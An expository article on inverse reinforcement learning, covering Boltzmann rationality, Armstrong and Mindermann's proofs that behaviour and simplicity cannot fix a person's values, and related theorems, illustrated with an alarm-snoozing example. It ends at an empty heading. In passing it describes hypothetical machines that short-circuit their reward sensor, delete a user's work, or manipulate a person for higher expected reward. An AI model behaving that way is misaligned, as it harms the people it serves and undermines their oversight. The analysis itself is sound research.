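# Minimal shared assumptions about human planning and values in inverse reinforcement learning

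## What inverse reinforcement learning must assume about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and each action a number, higher for what the person wants more. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 with two uses in mind, as a model of how humans and animals learn and as a way of giving a machine a goal. Researchers have mostly pursued the second. A machine that learns by trial and error needs a score to improve on, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write that score down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, repeats the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can show such a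 robot what to do far more easily than they can define a clean table in numbers. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

People's actions depend on what they want, how well they plan, what they believe and which mistakes they tend to make, but an observer sees only the actions. Somebody who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Every IRL algorithm therefore contains an assumption, stated or not, about how people turn wants into actions. It is still an open question whether one small set of assumptions could work for every use of IRL, and what could justify such a set.

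### From wants to behaviour and back

A person sets an alarm for six in the morning but snoozes until eight most days. Researchers would describe her morning as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of someone acting step by step under uncertainty. It has states (in bed at 6:10, in the kitchen at 7:00), actions (snooze, get up) and probabilities of moving to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Her policy is the rule for which action she takes in each state, or the probability that she takes each one.

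Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, whereas IRL starts from a policy, or a sample of behaviour, and searches for a reward function that could have produced it. This requires a link between reward functions and policies, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a planner. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A perfect planner returns the best possible policy for her rewards, while a greedy one returns a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward. A planner and a reward function that together yield the observed policy form a decomposition of that policy. The snoozer's policy has a great many decompositions,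 and IRL has to settle on one, or at least on a few.

The first IRL algorithms assumed that the demonstrator was a nearly perfect planner. They searched for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest possible margin. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes bad, so most researchers have since moved to a model that allows for mistakes by the demonstrator.

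### The usual assumption: noisy rationality

That model goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists it among the most common links between reward and policy:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on. It obeys the equation

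$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

in which $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ next. In words, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing she can do afterwards, averaged over where she might end up. The sign $\propto$ means that one computes the exponential for every available action and then divides by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

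The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best action. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls $\beta$ the "rationality constant" and describes this model as the most popular model of random choice in reward inference. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she approaches perfect choice. If one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other, she takes the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. At any fixed $\beta$ above 0, the less an action is worth, the less likely she is to choose it.

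Two different arguments lead to the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who settles for a reward that is good enough, within some margin of error. Many patterns of choice would meet that standard. The Boltzmann pattern is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most evenly spread and so adds the fewest further assumptions. Each margin of error corresponds to exactly one value of $\beta$. Rawat and Rust trace how economists reached the same exponential form from a different assumption. In the economists' account, the person picks the best action every time, but her rewards include private shocks that the observer cannot see, such as a bad night or a headache. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look to an observer like a noisy exponential rule. $Q$ must then allow for future shocks, but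 the larger difference is in what the choices mean. If the snoozer departs from her usual best choice one morning, that is a small failure on the satisficing account but the right choice, for reasons nobody recorded, on the economists' account. The exponential form is consistent with both accounts, so it does not determine which choices are mistakes.

The assumption is still in use. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of the people making these judgements.

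### One alarm, several wants

This kind of noise cannot explain why someone consistently errs in the same direction. If the snoozer stays in bed on nine mornings out of ten, the formula gives $\beta\,(Q_{\text{snooze}} - Q_{\text{up}}) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so snoozing has the higher value for any positive $\beta$. An IRL system that assumes Boltzmann rationality must therefore infer that she prefers to stay in bed. That may be right, but at least two other explanations fit her behavior equally well, as a few invented numbers show.

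| Reading | Worth of two more hours in bed | Worth of an early start | Weight of the early start in her choice at six | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the sleep | 3 | 1 | 1 | Move the alarm to eight and spare her the interruptions |
| She wants to be up but gives in | 3 | 5 | 1, because anything later than right now shrinks too much | Make snoozing harder, say with an alarm on the far side of the room |
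| She wants to be up but misjudges the time | 3 | 5 | 1, because she thinks another snooze will cost her only a few minutes | Announce the time, and how much of the morning has gone |

In every row, staying in bed beats the early start by two units at the moment of choice. With $\beta$ at 1.1, all three versions of her snooze on nine mornings out of ten, and the alarm clock's log would be the same for each. But they need different help. Moving the alarm to eight serves the woman who wants the sleep and permanently fails the other two. Knowing the reward function would not be enough to choose the right help either. The woman who gives in and the woman who misjudges the time have identical rewards, but announcing the time does little for the woman who gives in, because she already knows how late it is.

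Psychologists have documented both kinds of failing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. People who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 sometimes take the $100 once the thirty days have passed and they can have it immediately. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would not switch. The example of misjudged time is a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline without wanting to. A system with the wrong theory of the student's error could do serious damage. If it attributed the student's late nights of writing to a preference for immediate rewards, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

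IRL has particular trouble with false or partial beliefs because, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out, it typically assumes that the person has an accurate and complete picture of the task. The paper's comparison uses a simulated driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. To let standard IRL account for drivers with limited attention, the researchers allowed its model of drivers to include an extra reward for driving over the ice. Standard IRL would then model a driver who had not noticed the ice as one who liked driving over it.

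Some people plan to snooze, which complicates the picture further. In *Effects of using a snooze alarm on sleep inertia after morning awakening*, Ogawa, Kaizuma-Ueyama and Hayashi (2022) surveyed Japanese university students. About 70% of those who ever used an alarm or similar tool often used the snooze function. Of these snooze users, 50.7% said they were worried that a single alarm would not wake them in time, and 35.6% wanted to feel secure about waking before they went to sleep. On average, they set the first alarm about twenty minutes before they meant to get up. For these students, the ignored alarm is part of a plan that is working, and a machine that "fixed" it in any of the three ways above would be a nuisance. This reading fits a two-hour snooze less well, since only three of the 211 students who described their settings started more than an hour ahead. Snoozing is common. According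 to Mass General Brigham's *Don't hit snooze on new research about waking up each morning*, a hospital system's account of a sleep study, people pressed the snooze button on close to 56% of 3 million nights, though even heavy users averaged only 20 minutes a day. It matters that Ogawa and colleagues learned the students' reasons by asking them.

An observer who can only watch may learn more by watching for longer, but only with further assumptions about people. If the snoozer has paid for a gym class at seven and swears when she misses it, most people would conclude that she wants to be up. They would be assuming, for instance, that people pay for what they want and that swearing signals regret. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in a footnote about a poker player who may be playing for money or for love. They grant that seeing her in other circumstances would tell us which, but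 only because we already assume a great deal about people.

### Where the question comes from

In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), described what he called the "easy goal inference problem". It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is "easy" because it removes the two usual obstacles, too little data and too little computing power, but Christiano still considered it wide open.

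Christiano argued that predicting the snoozer perfectly would let a machine imitate her, snoozing included, but not do better than she does. To do better, the machine needs a model of her errors, so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. This is why he called the error model "the main affair". Engineers can't train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because a prediction can be accurate without separating the good part of a decision from the bad. He accepted that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains. They can work for driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but he expected them to fail for designing a city or running a company. He was also unsure that the general question has an answer, and suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the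 question was badly posed than to settle it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, and that preferring simple explanations does not help. They end with the puzzle that people constantly infer what others want, which seems impossible given the theorems. Friends of someone who keeps hitting snooze form views about whether she is lazy, tired or bad at managing time, and their views tend to agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, the friends must share some prior beliefs that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. As the ideal next step, they propose uncovering "minimal normative assumptions". These would be weaker than noisy rationality, which takes no account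 of bias, but stronger than a preference for simplicity, which leaves the rewards undetermined.

The argument from agreement shows that observers have something in common if they agree when their data do not force them to, but it does not show that what they share is small or correct. Evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann cite for another purpose suggests that the agreement is also patchy. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

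### What "minimal" and "shared" can mean

An assumption can be "minimal" in at least three senses. It may add little information to the data. According to the entropy argument, Boltzmann rationality is minimal in this sense because it assumes nothing beyond how well the person does. An assumption may also be logically weak, meaning that it excludes few combinations of planner and reward function and holds under many theories of how people think. Boltzmann rationality is strong by this measure, since it fixes the entire planner except for one number. Shah and colleagues relax it to the claim that people are "close" to optimal, which constrains any one choice correspondingly less. Finally, an assumption may involve few contested value judgements, so that people who disagree about how to live could all accept it. "She would be better off getting up at six" is short and would settle the alarm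 case at once, but it is not minimal in this sense because many people, possibly including the snoozer, would reject it.

"Shared" is also ambiguous. It can mean shared across people, so that the same assumption covers the snoozer and the neighbour who gets up at the first ring. We must then specify whether people share only the form of the model or its parameter values too. Assuming a separate $\beta$ for each person is much weaker than assuming one $\beta$ for everybody. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes the standard practice as treating $\beta$ as a fixed measure of how noisy human feedback is overall.

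"Shared" can also mean shared across one person's tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They concede that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have rules of thumb specific to particular tasks. For example, someone who handles alarms badly may still plan well in chess.

Assumptions can also be shared across applications, so that the engineers behind a route planner, an alarm clock and a chatbot could all start from the same ones. Boltzmann rationality comes closest to this in practice, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers it as a single formalism for learning rewards from many kinds of human behaviour. But its wide use among engineers does not show that people make the same kind of mistakes in all those applications.

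### Four questions and seven candidates

An assumption should meet four criteria to belong in a common set. It should remove enough ambiguity about how to interpret behaviour to determine what a machine should do, be true of people, hold across applications, and be acceptable to the people it judges, including those whose behaviour it classes as a mistake. It is hard to do well on all four, because a weaker assumption is more likely to be true and accepted but rules out fewer interpretations. An assumption strong enough to single out one reward function can be false in more ways.

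Researchers have proposed, or implicitly relied on, about seven candidate assumptions. Some restrict the planner, some restrict the reward function, and others broaden what counts as evidence.

- People do better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the theory that the snoozer hates her bed and is simply very bad at leaving it.
- People plan alike in similar tasks, so that what the snoozer does on Saturdays is a guide to how she decides on Mondays.
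- The observer knows the reward in some tasks, such as a tennis match that the players are trying to win, and can study people's planning there before inferring their wants elsewhere.
- The observer knows what people believe and how steeply they discount the future; economists often assume that beliefs match the true probabilities and fix the discount factor in advance.
- People share some basic values, so that certain reward functions are unlikely for anyone from the outset.
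- People's sincere reports about what they want, and about which of their own actions were mistakes, count as evidence alongside their behaviour.
- The structure of a person's thinking counts as evidence too, since two people can reach the same action by different steps, one snoozer after checking the clock and another without ever looking at it.

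## Proofs that behaviour and simplicity do not fix a person's values

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour and simplicity cannot settle this split, but they prove only part of that claim. They support the rest with looser arguments, which critics have focused on.

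### Any reward fits any behaviour

According to their Theorem 1, for any reward function and any policy there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. The snoozer's behaviour therefore cannot refute the claim that she cares only about stamps, because one possible planner turns a love of stamps into snoozing until eight. Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions.

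IRL researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless, since doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. The second is that a person's behaviour in one environment may not reveal what they would prefer in another. Observing a perfectly rational person in enough environments resolves this, but observing a fallible person may not, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce their behaviour in all of them.

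To measure how much this ignorance matters, Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues about machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, giving the highest possible reading. The robot could ignore the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but without further information, the cake reading might be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similar signal, a distorted version of what a perfect planner would have done.

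The proof uses mirror images. Every reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1 has a mirror image, $1-R$. Every fault in the signal has a mirrored fault too, and the two reversals cancel, so a machine gets the same readings in both worlds and acts the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to $t$. Let $M$ be the most and $m$ the least that any policy could earn in the original world, which makes $t-m$ the most that any policy could earn in the mirror world. If the machine earns $G$ in the original world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world, and its two regrets add up to

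$$(M-G) + \big((t-m)-(t-G)\big) = M-m$$

At least one of the regrets is therefore half of $M-m$ or more, where $M-m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy.

Suppose a machine decides on each of ten mornings whether to get the snoozer up at six. Either each early start is worth 1 to her and each lie-in 0, or the other way round. If the machine gets her up on $k$ mornings, it loses $10-k$ if she values early starts and $k$ if she values lie-ins. It minimises its worst-case loss by getting her up on five mornings, which loses 5 in either case, half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later theorem with the same bound of one half and a similar example, in which a machine can do no better than alternate between two states. That theorem requires a large enough set of possible rewards, and the bound arises from rewards whose opposites are also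 possible. Somebody who could rule out one reward in each opposite pair would escape the bound.

The bound describes the worst case. No machine can guarantee a smaller loss, though one might still do well for any actual person. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault leaves no connection between the signal and the true reward. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, saw little novelty in applying the theorem to human preferences and advised them to emphasize simplicity instead.

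### Three degenerate decompositions

Theorems of this kind usually lose their force once we favour simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends. For example, a preference for simplicity might remove a planner that turns a love of stamps into snoozing, because it looks contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that some of the emptiest explanations are also among the simplest.

They construct three decompositions. Their proofs use policies that always take the same action in the same state, so the example assumes that the snoozer always snoozes at six and gets up at eight. The table shows the rewards that each decomposition assigns to her possible actions.

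| Decomposition | What the planner does | Snooze at six | Get up at six | Snooze at eight | Get up at eight | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything at all, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Keep everything as it is |
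| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Get her up at six and send her back to bed at eight |

The greedy decomposition gives a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. The anti-greedy decomposition reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. All three predict her behaviour perfectly.

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts are useless for distinguishing her mistakes from her wishes. Under the first two she never makes a mistake, and under the third she makes one every time she acts. A sensible decomposition would count only some of her actions as mistakes, perhaps with a serious one at six and none at eight.

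### Why these decompositions are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. A simplicity prior built on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

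Program length depends on the programming language. Anyone could rig a language so that the sensible account of the snoozer is the one-character program "0" and every rival is enormously long. An account's length differs between any two languages by at most a fixed amount, the length of a description of one language in the other, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann use a definition made for their purpose, calling a language $c$-reasonable if converting any decomposition into one of the three degenerate ones, or into its own double negative, never adds more than $c$ bits.

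The rest follows quickly. Take the shortest program for any decomposition that fits the snoozer, and add an instruction to apply its planner to its reward, which yields her policy. Then add a few lines that wrap the policy up, for instance "ignore the reward and return this policy", with a reward of zero everywhere. For the greedy version, the added lines are "reward 1 for what this policy does and 0 for anything else", along with a search for the highest number. In a $c$-reasonable language, therefore,

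$$K(\text{degenerate}) \le K(\text{any decomposition that fits}) + c$$

Here $K$ is the complexity. The inequality holds even when the decomposition on the right is the simplest one, so all three degenerate decompositions are within $c$ bits of the minimum complexity (Proposition 7).

Proposition 8 concerns whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. In the earlier example of a snoozer who wants to be up but gives in, two more hours in bed are worth 3 to her and an early start is worth 5. If these rewards are changed to −3 and −5, and her new planner flips the sign of every reward and then gives in exactly as before, her behaviour stays the same and the complexity changes by at most $c$ bits. But a machine that maximises the original rewards will help her get up, whereas one that maximises the new rewards will keep her in bed, because −3 is greater than −5.

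Proposition 7 allows a difference in length of up to a constant $c$, and even a small difference in length can mean a large difference in probability. If $c$ were 20 bits, a sensible decomposition could be 20 bits shorter than every degenerate one without contradicting the proposition. A prior that halves with each bit would then favour it by about a million to one. A NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint about an earlier draft, in which a constant of this kind had no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in defence that the added steps are short in any ordinary language. Finding the highest number, for example, takes a loop and a comparison.

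A small $c$ matters less for Proposition 8. A programmer can write "take the lowest" as briefly as "take the highest", so there is no general reason for the correct sign to give a shorter program.

### The step without a proof

To show that a simplicity prior picks the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible decomposition to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones, which is their Conjecture 9. A sensible decomposition is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They do not define it formally, and they note that a formal definition would probably already solve the whole problem. They give three reasons for the conjecture.

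A sensible decomposition of behaviour into planning and values has to describe human error in great detail. The paper cites an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to pull people's estimates, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The decomposition has to fix the size of this effect in every situation, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The task looks simpler than it is because people find it easy to recognise a bias.

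They also argue that much of this detail is missing from the policy. Besides the disagreements between cultures and between people described earlier, they cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how someone assesses their own values. Two judges who knew everything the snoozer would ever do could still decompose that behaviour differently, and each decomposition would partly reflect the judge who made it.

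Their remaining argument is that people have theorised about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring what people want from how they behave. They call this indicative, but not proof.

The conjecture began as a formal assumption in the draft reviewed for NeurIPS, which held that the map of a person's biases is complex even for someone who knows the policy. One reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, then found the authors' reply convincing and raised the score. The published paper states the claim as a conjecture. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without having any human perform a task, and that existing IRL methods work well enough in practice despite the ambiguity. The last point carries some weight when a machine only has to copy a skilled driver, but little when it has to do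 better than the person, which was Christiano's concern.

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, describes somebody bidding for chocolate in an auction designed so that the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. In an example with invented numbers, she bids 8 for milk chocolate and 4 for dark, and each bid moves by 1 towards a number the announcer has just mentioned. She may simply prefer milk. She may prefer dark but mistakenly let the word "sweet" add 4 to her bids and the word "sour" take 4 off. Or she may prefer dark and get real pleasure from chocolate described as sweet. The announced number may mislead her, or she may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has recently heard. Combining the three explanations of her chocolate bids with the two explanations of the shift gives six decompositions, all with identical bids.

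An obvious test is to let the bidder choose the announced number. A bidder who enjoys naming a price close to that number should choose a low one, so that she pays less and still gets that enjoyment, while a bidder who knows that the number misleads her should choose her own valuation. Armstrong replies that the test works only for someone who already assumes that people want money, pursue it fairly efficiently, and either know about anchoring or think the number irrelevant. Without those assumptions, we can always add another reward, such as a liking for naming one's true valuation when asked. He is right that every such experiment relies on background beliefs about people. He also claims that the fully rational reading will always be the simplest, however many experiments we run. That claim comes from the earlier paper, where it depends on Conjecture 9.

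### Counting time as well as length

The greedy decomposition looks like a program that is short but slow. To find the action with the highest reward, the planner has to run the person's entire policy once for each available action, so with a hundred actions it does a hundred times the work. A measure of simplicity that also penalises running time might therefore rank the sensible decomposition first again.

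In Appendix A of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann try two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither rules out the indifferent planner, which doesn't use the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. For the greedy and anti-greedy planners, the argument also assumes that the planner can read the reward function's code. It can then recognise the pattern "1 for what this policy does", skip the search and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

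Limiting only the reward's complexity does not rule out the degenerate decompositions, since a zero reward is as simple as a reward can be. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails in the same way, since the greedy planner is also very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but it allows hybrids, such as one in which the snoozer is indifferent before noon and greedy afterwards. These results show that degenerate decompositions remain simple without showing that the sensible one is complex, so the gap left by Conjecture 9 remains under these measures too.

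*Agents and Devices* (2018) encounters a related difficulty in comparing two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour: that it pursues a goal, or that it follows fixed rules, like a device that moves along walls. Penalising rule-based explanations for running time gives goal-based ones an unfair advantage, because their planning time is not penalised, and almost anything may then look like an agent. The paper suggests penalising goal-based explanations more, for example by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. But choosing that extra penalty requires knowing which systems ought to count as agents, and a simplicity prior was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary.

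### The comparison with physics

If the argument works, it appears to apply to physics as well, yet hardly anyone concludes that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and this pair also has degenerate versions. The universe might have started out empty, with a single law that specifies its whole history. Or the initial conditions might contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Either version can include the shortest real description of the history, so each is at most slightly longer than that description, as in Proposition 7.

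The comparison shows a weakness in the case for Conjecture 9. A sensible decomposition may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. In that case, the copy of the snoozer's policy inside the indifferent planner would consist of the sensible planner and the sensible reward, and a search for the shortest program would find those first. Proposition 7 is consistent with this possibility. The fact that a decomposition contains information beyond the policy does not exclude it either, since any method of generating something contains more information than the thing it generates. A long record of failure also proves little, since physicists have not finished their theory.

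Armstrong and others have given several answers to this objection, of varying strength. One is that a couple of bits are enough to exclude the three degenerate decompositions, but similar ones will take their place, and excluding those too will end up requiring someone to specify the sensible decomposition by hand. The hybrids make this answer credible, but it assumes the disputed point that many empty decompositions are shorter than the sensible one.

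Another answer is based on the amount of information in a sensible decomposition, which yields both the policy and how far the person falls short in each situation. If these were unrelated, describing both would take more information than describing the policy alone. But if the sensible decomposition is the shortest description that generates the behaviour, it also yields the person's errors without being any longer. The answer therefore assumes Conjecture 9 and gives no independent support for it.

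Critics argue that any scientific theory can be changed in two ways that cancel out, and that nobody worries about the altered versions. The sign of the reward provides a better reply. In physics, the altered version makes the same predictions, which are what most people want from a theory. The altered account of the snoozer also makes the same predictions, but it reverses the sign of the reward, so a machine that relied on it would pursue the opposite goal.

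The two cases also differ in the data. The same laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so history contains countless examples of them acting on different inputs. A person supplies one policy, from one planner and one reward, and the reward is never observed. This difference matters for questions about what would have happened under other conditions. A physicist who asks how high the tides would be with a heavier Moon needs the real laws, since the "law" that lists everything in history would leave the tides unchanged. Physicists can test such answers by setting up new starting conditions. To run a similar test on the snoozer, an observer would have to change what she wants without changing how she plans. Tasks with a known reward come closest to this, although they require assuming that she plans the same way in them.

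Even if critics are right about the shortest program, the most serious doubt about simplicity remains, because nobody has shown that such a program for a human being would have just two parts, one for planning and one for wanting. It might have dozens, including parts for sleepiness, habit, mood and promises to friends. Somebody would still have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes a way of seeing things as having preferences, though not necessarily as rational in pursuing them. If a person's wants depend partly on how we interpret the person, the shortest description of the mechanism need not contain them.

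People use something like Occam's razor to judge each other's motives. Suppose a man gives little to charity, and gives it where others can see. He may care about the poor and have separate reasons for giving little and for giving in public, or he may want others to think he cares. Most people would find the second explanation simpler and believe it. Simplicity helps them choose here because their other assumptions have already narrowed the options to recognisably human motives. They never consider that he might want nothing and give by reflex.

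The comparison with physics does not affect Theorem 1, the regret bound or the ambiguity of sign. Proposition 7 also still holds as a result about near ties in length. The stronger conclusion, that a simplicity prior will favour a degenerate decomposition, depends on a plausible but unproved conjecture.

### Adding a test of skill

Another way to repair simplicity is to give it a second criterion: a goal should be simple to state, and the person's behaviour should serve it better than most other behaviour would. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has developed a proposal along these lines. In one version, the score of a reward function $R$ is

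$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{2^{-K(R)}}{\Pr[\text{a random policy does at least as well by } R]}$$

Suppose we watch the snoozer for 30 mornings and she stays in bed on 27 of them. Suppose also that a random policy is a coin toss each morning, and that "stay in bed" and "get up at six" each take five bits to state.

| Candidate goal | Bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
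| Do exactly what she did, written out morning by morning | 30 | 1 in about a billion | 1 |
| Stay in bed | 5 | 1 in about 237,000 | About 7,400 |
| Get up at six | 5 | Almost certain | About 0.03 |
| Nothing matters | 1 | Certain | 0.5 |

The greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy decompositions all do much worse than "stay in bed". The anti-greedy one does badly because any policy does at least as well as hers at avoiding what she did. The criterion also determines the sign of the reward, because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want. That assumption is substantive, close to the first of the seven candidates, and goes beyond simplicity. But if she wants to be up and gives in, her real goal ranks last in the table.

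This version also has a technical flaw. Her thirty mornings can be described in about 17 bits by listing only the three exceptions. "Do exactly what she did" would then score about 8,000, more than "stay in bed". Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior as well, so that simple policies come up more often, fixes this by bringing the score of "do exactly what she did" back to about 1. But the score of "stay in bed" falls too, because the simple policy "always snooze" serves that goal at least as well as she does. Under the corrected criterion, there is little evidence that she is pursuing any goal.

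The criterion works better for a strong chess player. The aim of winning takes a few lines to state, while a program that plays well in reasonable time is long. This contrast would shrink with unlimited computing power, because a short program could search every possible game. Kosoy's earlier formulation therefore also penalises the use of time and memory, though someone has to choose the size of those penalties. She conjectured that a person who scores highly enough for two different goals would be well served by a machine pursuing either, but later said that her formal statement of this was probably false. The criterion is therefore most informative about skilled behaviour and least informative where people fail to achieve what they want.

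MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt a method from IRL to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. Their measure reaches its maximum for both the unique best way of serving a goal and the unique worst way. It can identify the anti-greedy snoozer as strongly goal-directed, but it cannot determine whether she is pursuing a given goal or its opposite.

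### Simplicity as a guide to action

Even a prior that favoured the sensible decomposition might not make a machine safe. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can manipulate a person into pursuing something new. In an example with invented numbers, honest help would bring her 40 units of what she really wants. The machine could instead make her pursue something easy, which would yield 100 units of the new reward and still leave her 38 of the old. If the machine assigns a 5% probability to the new reward being what she wanted all along, manipulation has an expected value of $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 38 = 41.1$. This is more than the 40 from honest help, so the machine would manipulate her despite assigning a 95% probability to this going against her wishes.

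*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions the link between simplicity and good decisions more generally. It finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and it objects that discussions of Occam's razor rarely address whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good choices. It also quotes Sterkenburg (2025), who uses statistical learning theory to defend simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. That defence may help with learning from limited data, but it offers little help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has all the data and every decomposition under consideration already predicts the person perfectly.

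*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this result as showing that simplicity is not enough in general to infer rewards, so it uses behaviour on tasks where researchers know the reward or can label it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world, which behaviour also leaves partly undetermined. It examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given that uncertainty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person is already close to optimal. It assumes instead that she is learning, meaning that either her average regret shrinks towards zero or her behaviour converges to Boltzmann rationality. It proves guarantees on how well some methods infer her reward, and shows that no such guarantee is possible for others.

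## Theorems on what each added assumption recovers

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer assumes nothing about the planner. Most other theorems in IRL assume a specific planner and unlimited data, and describe which reward functions still fit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect many of these results and also address the practical question of whether the inferred reward will be mostly right if the assumed planner is mostly right.

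Their theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable, and use two standards for an inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, so that a machine could also tell which of two imperfect policies a person would prefer.

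### What each planner reveals

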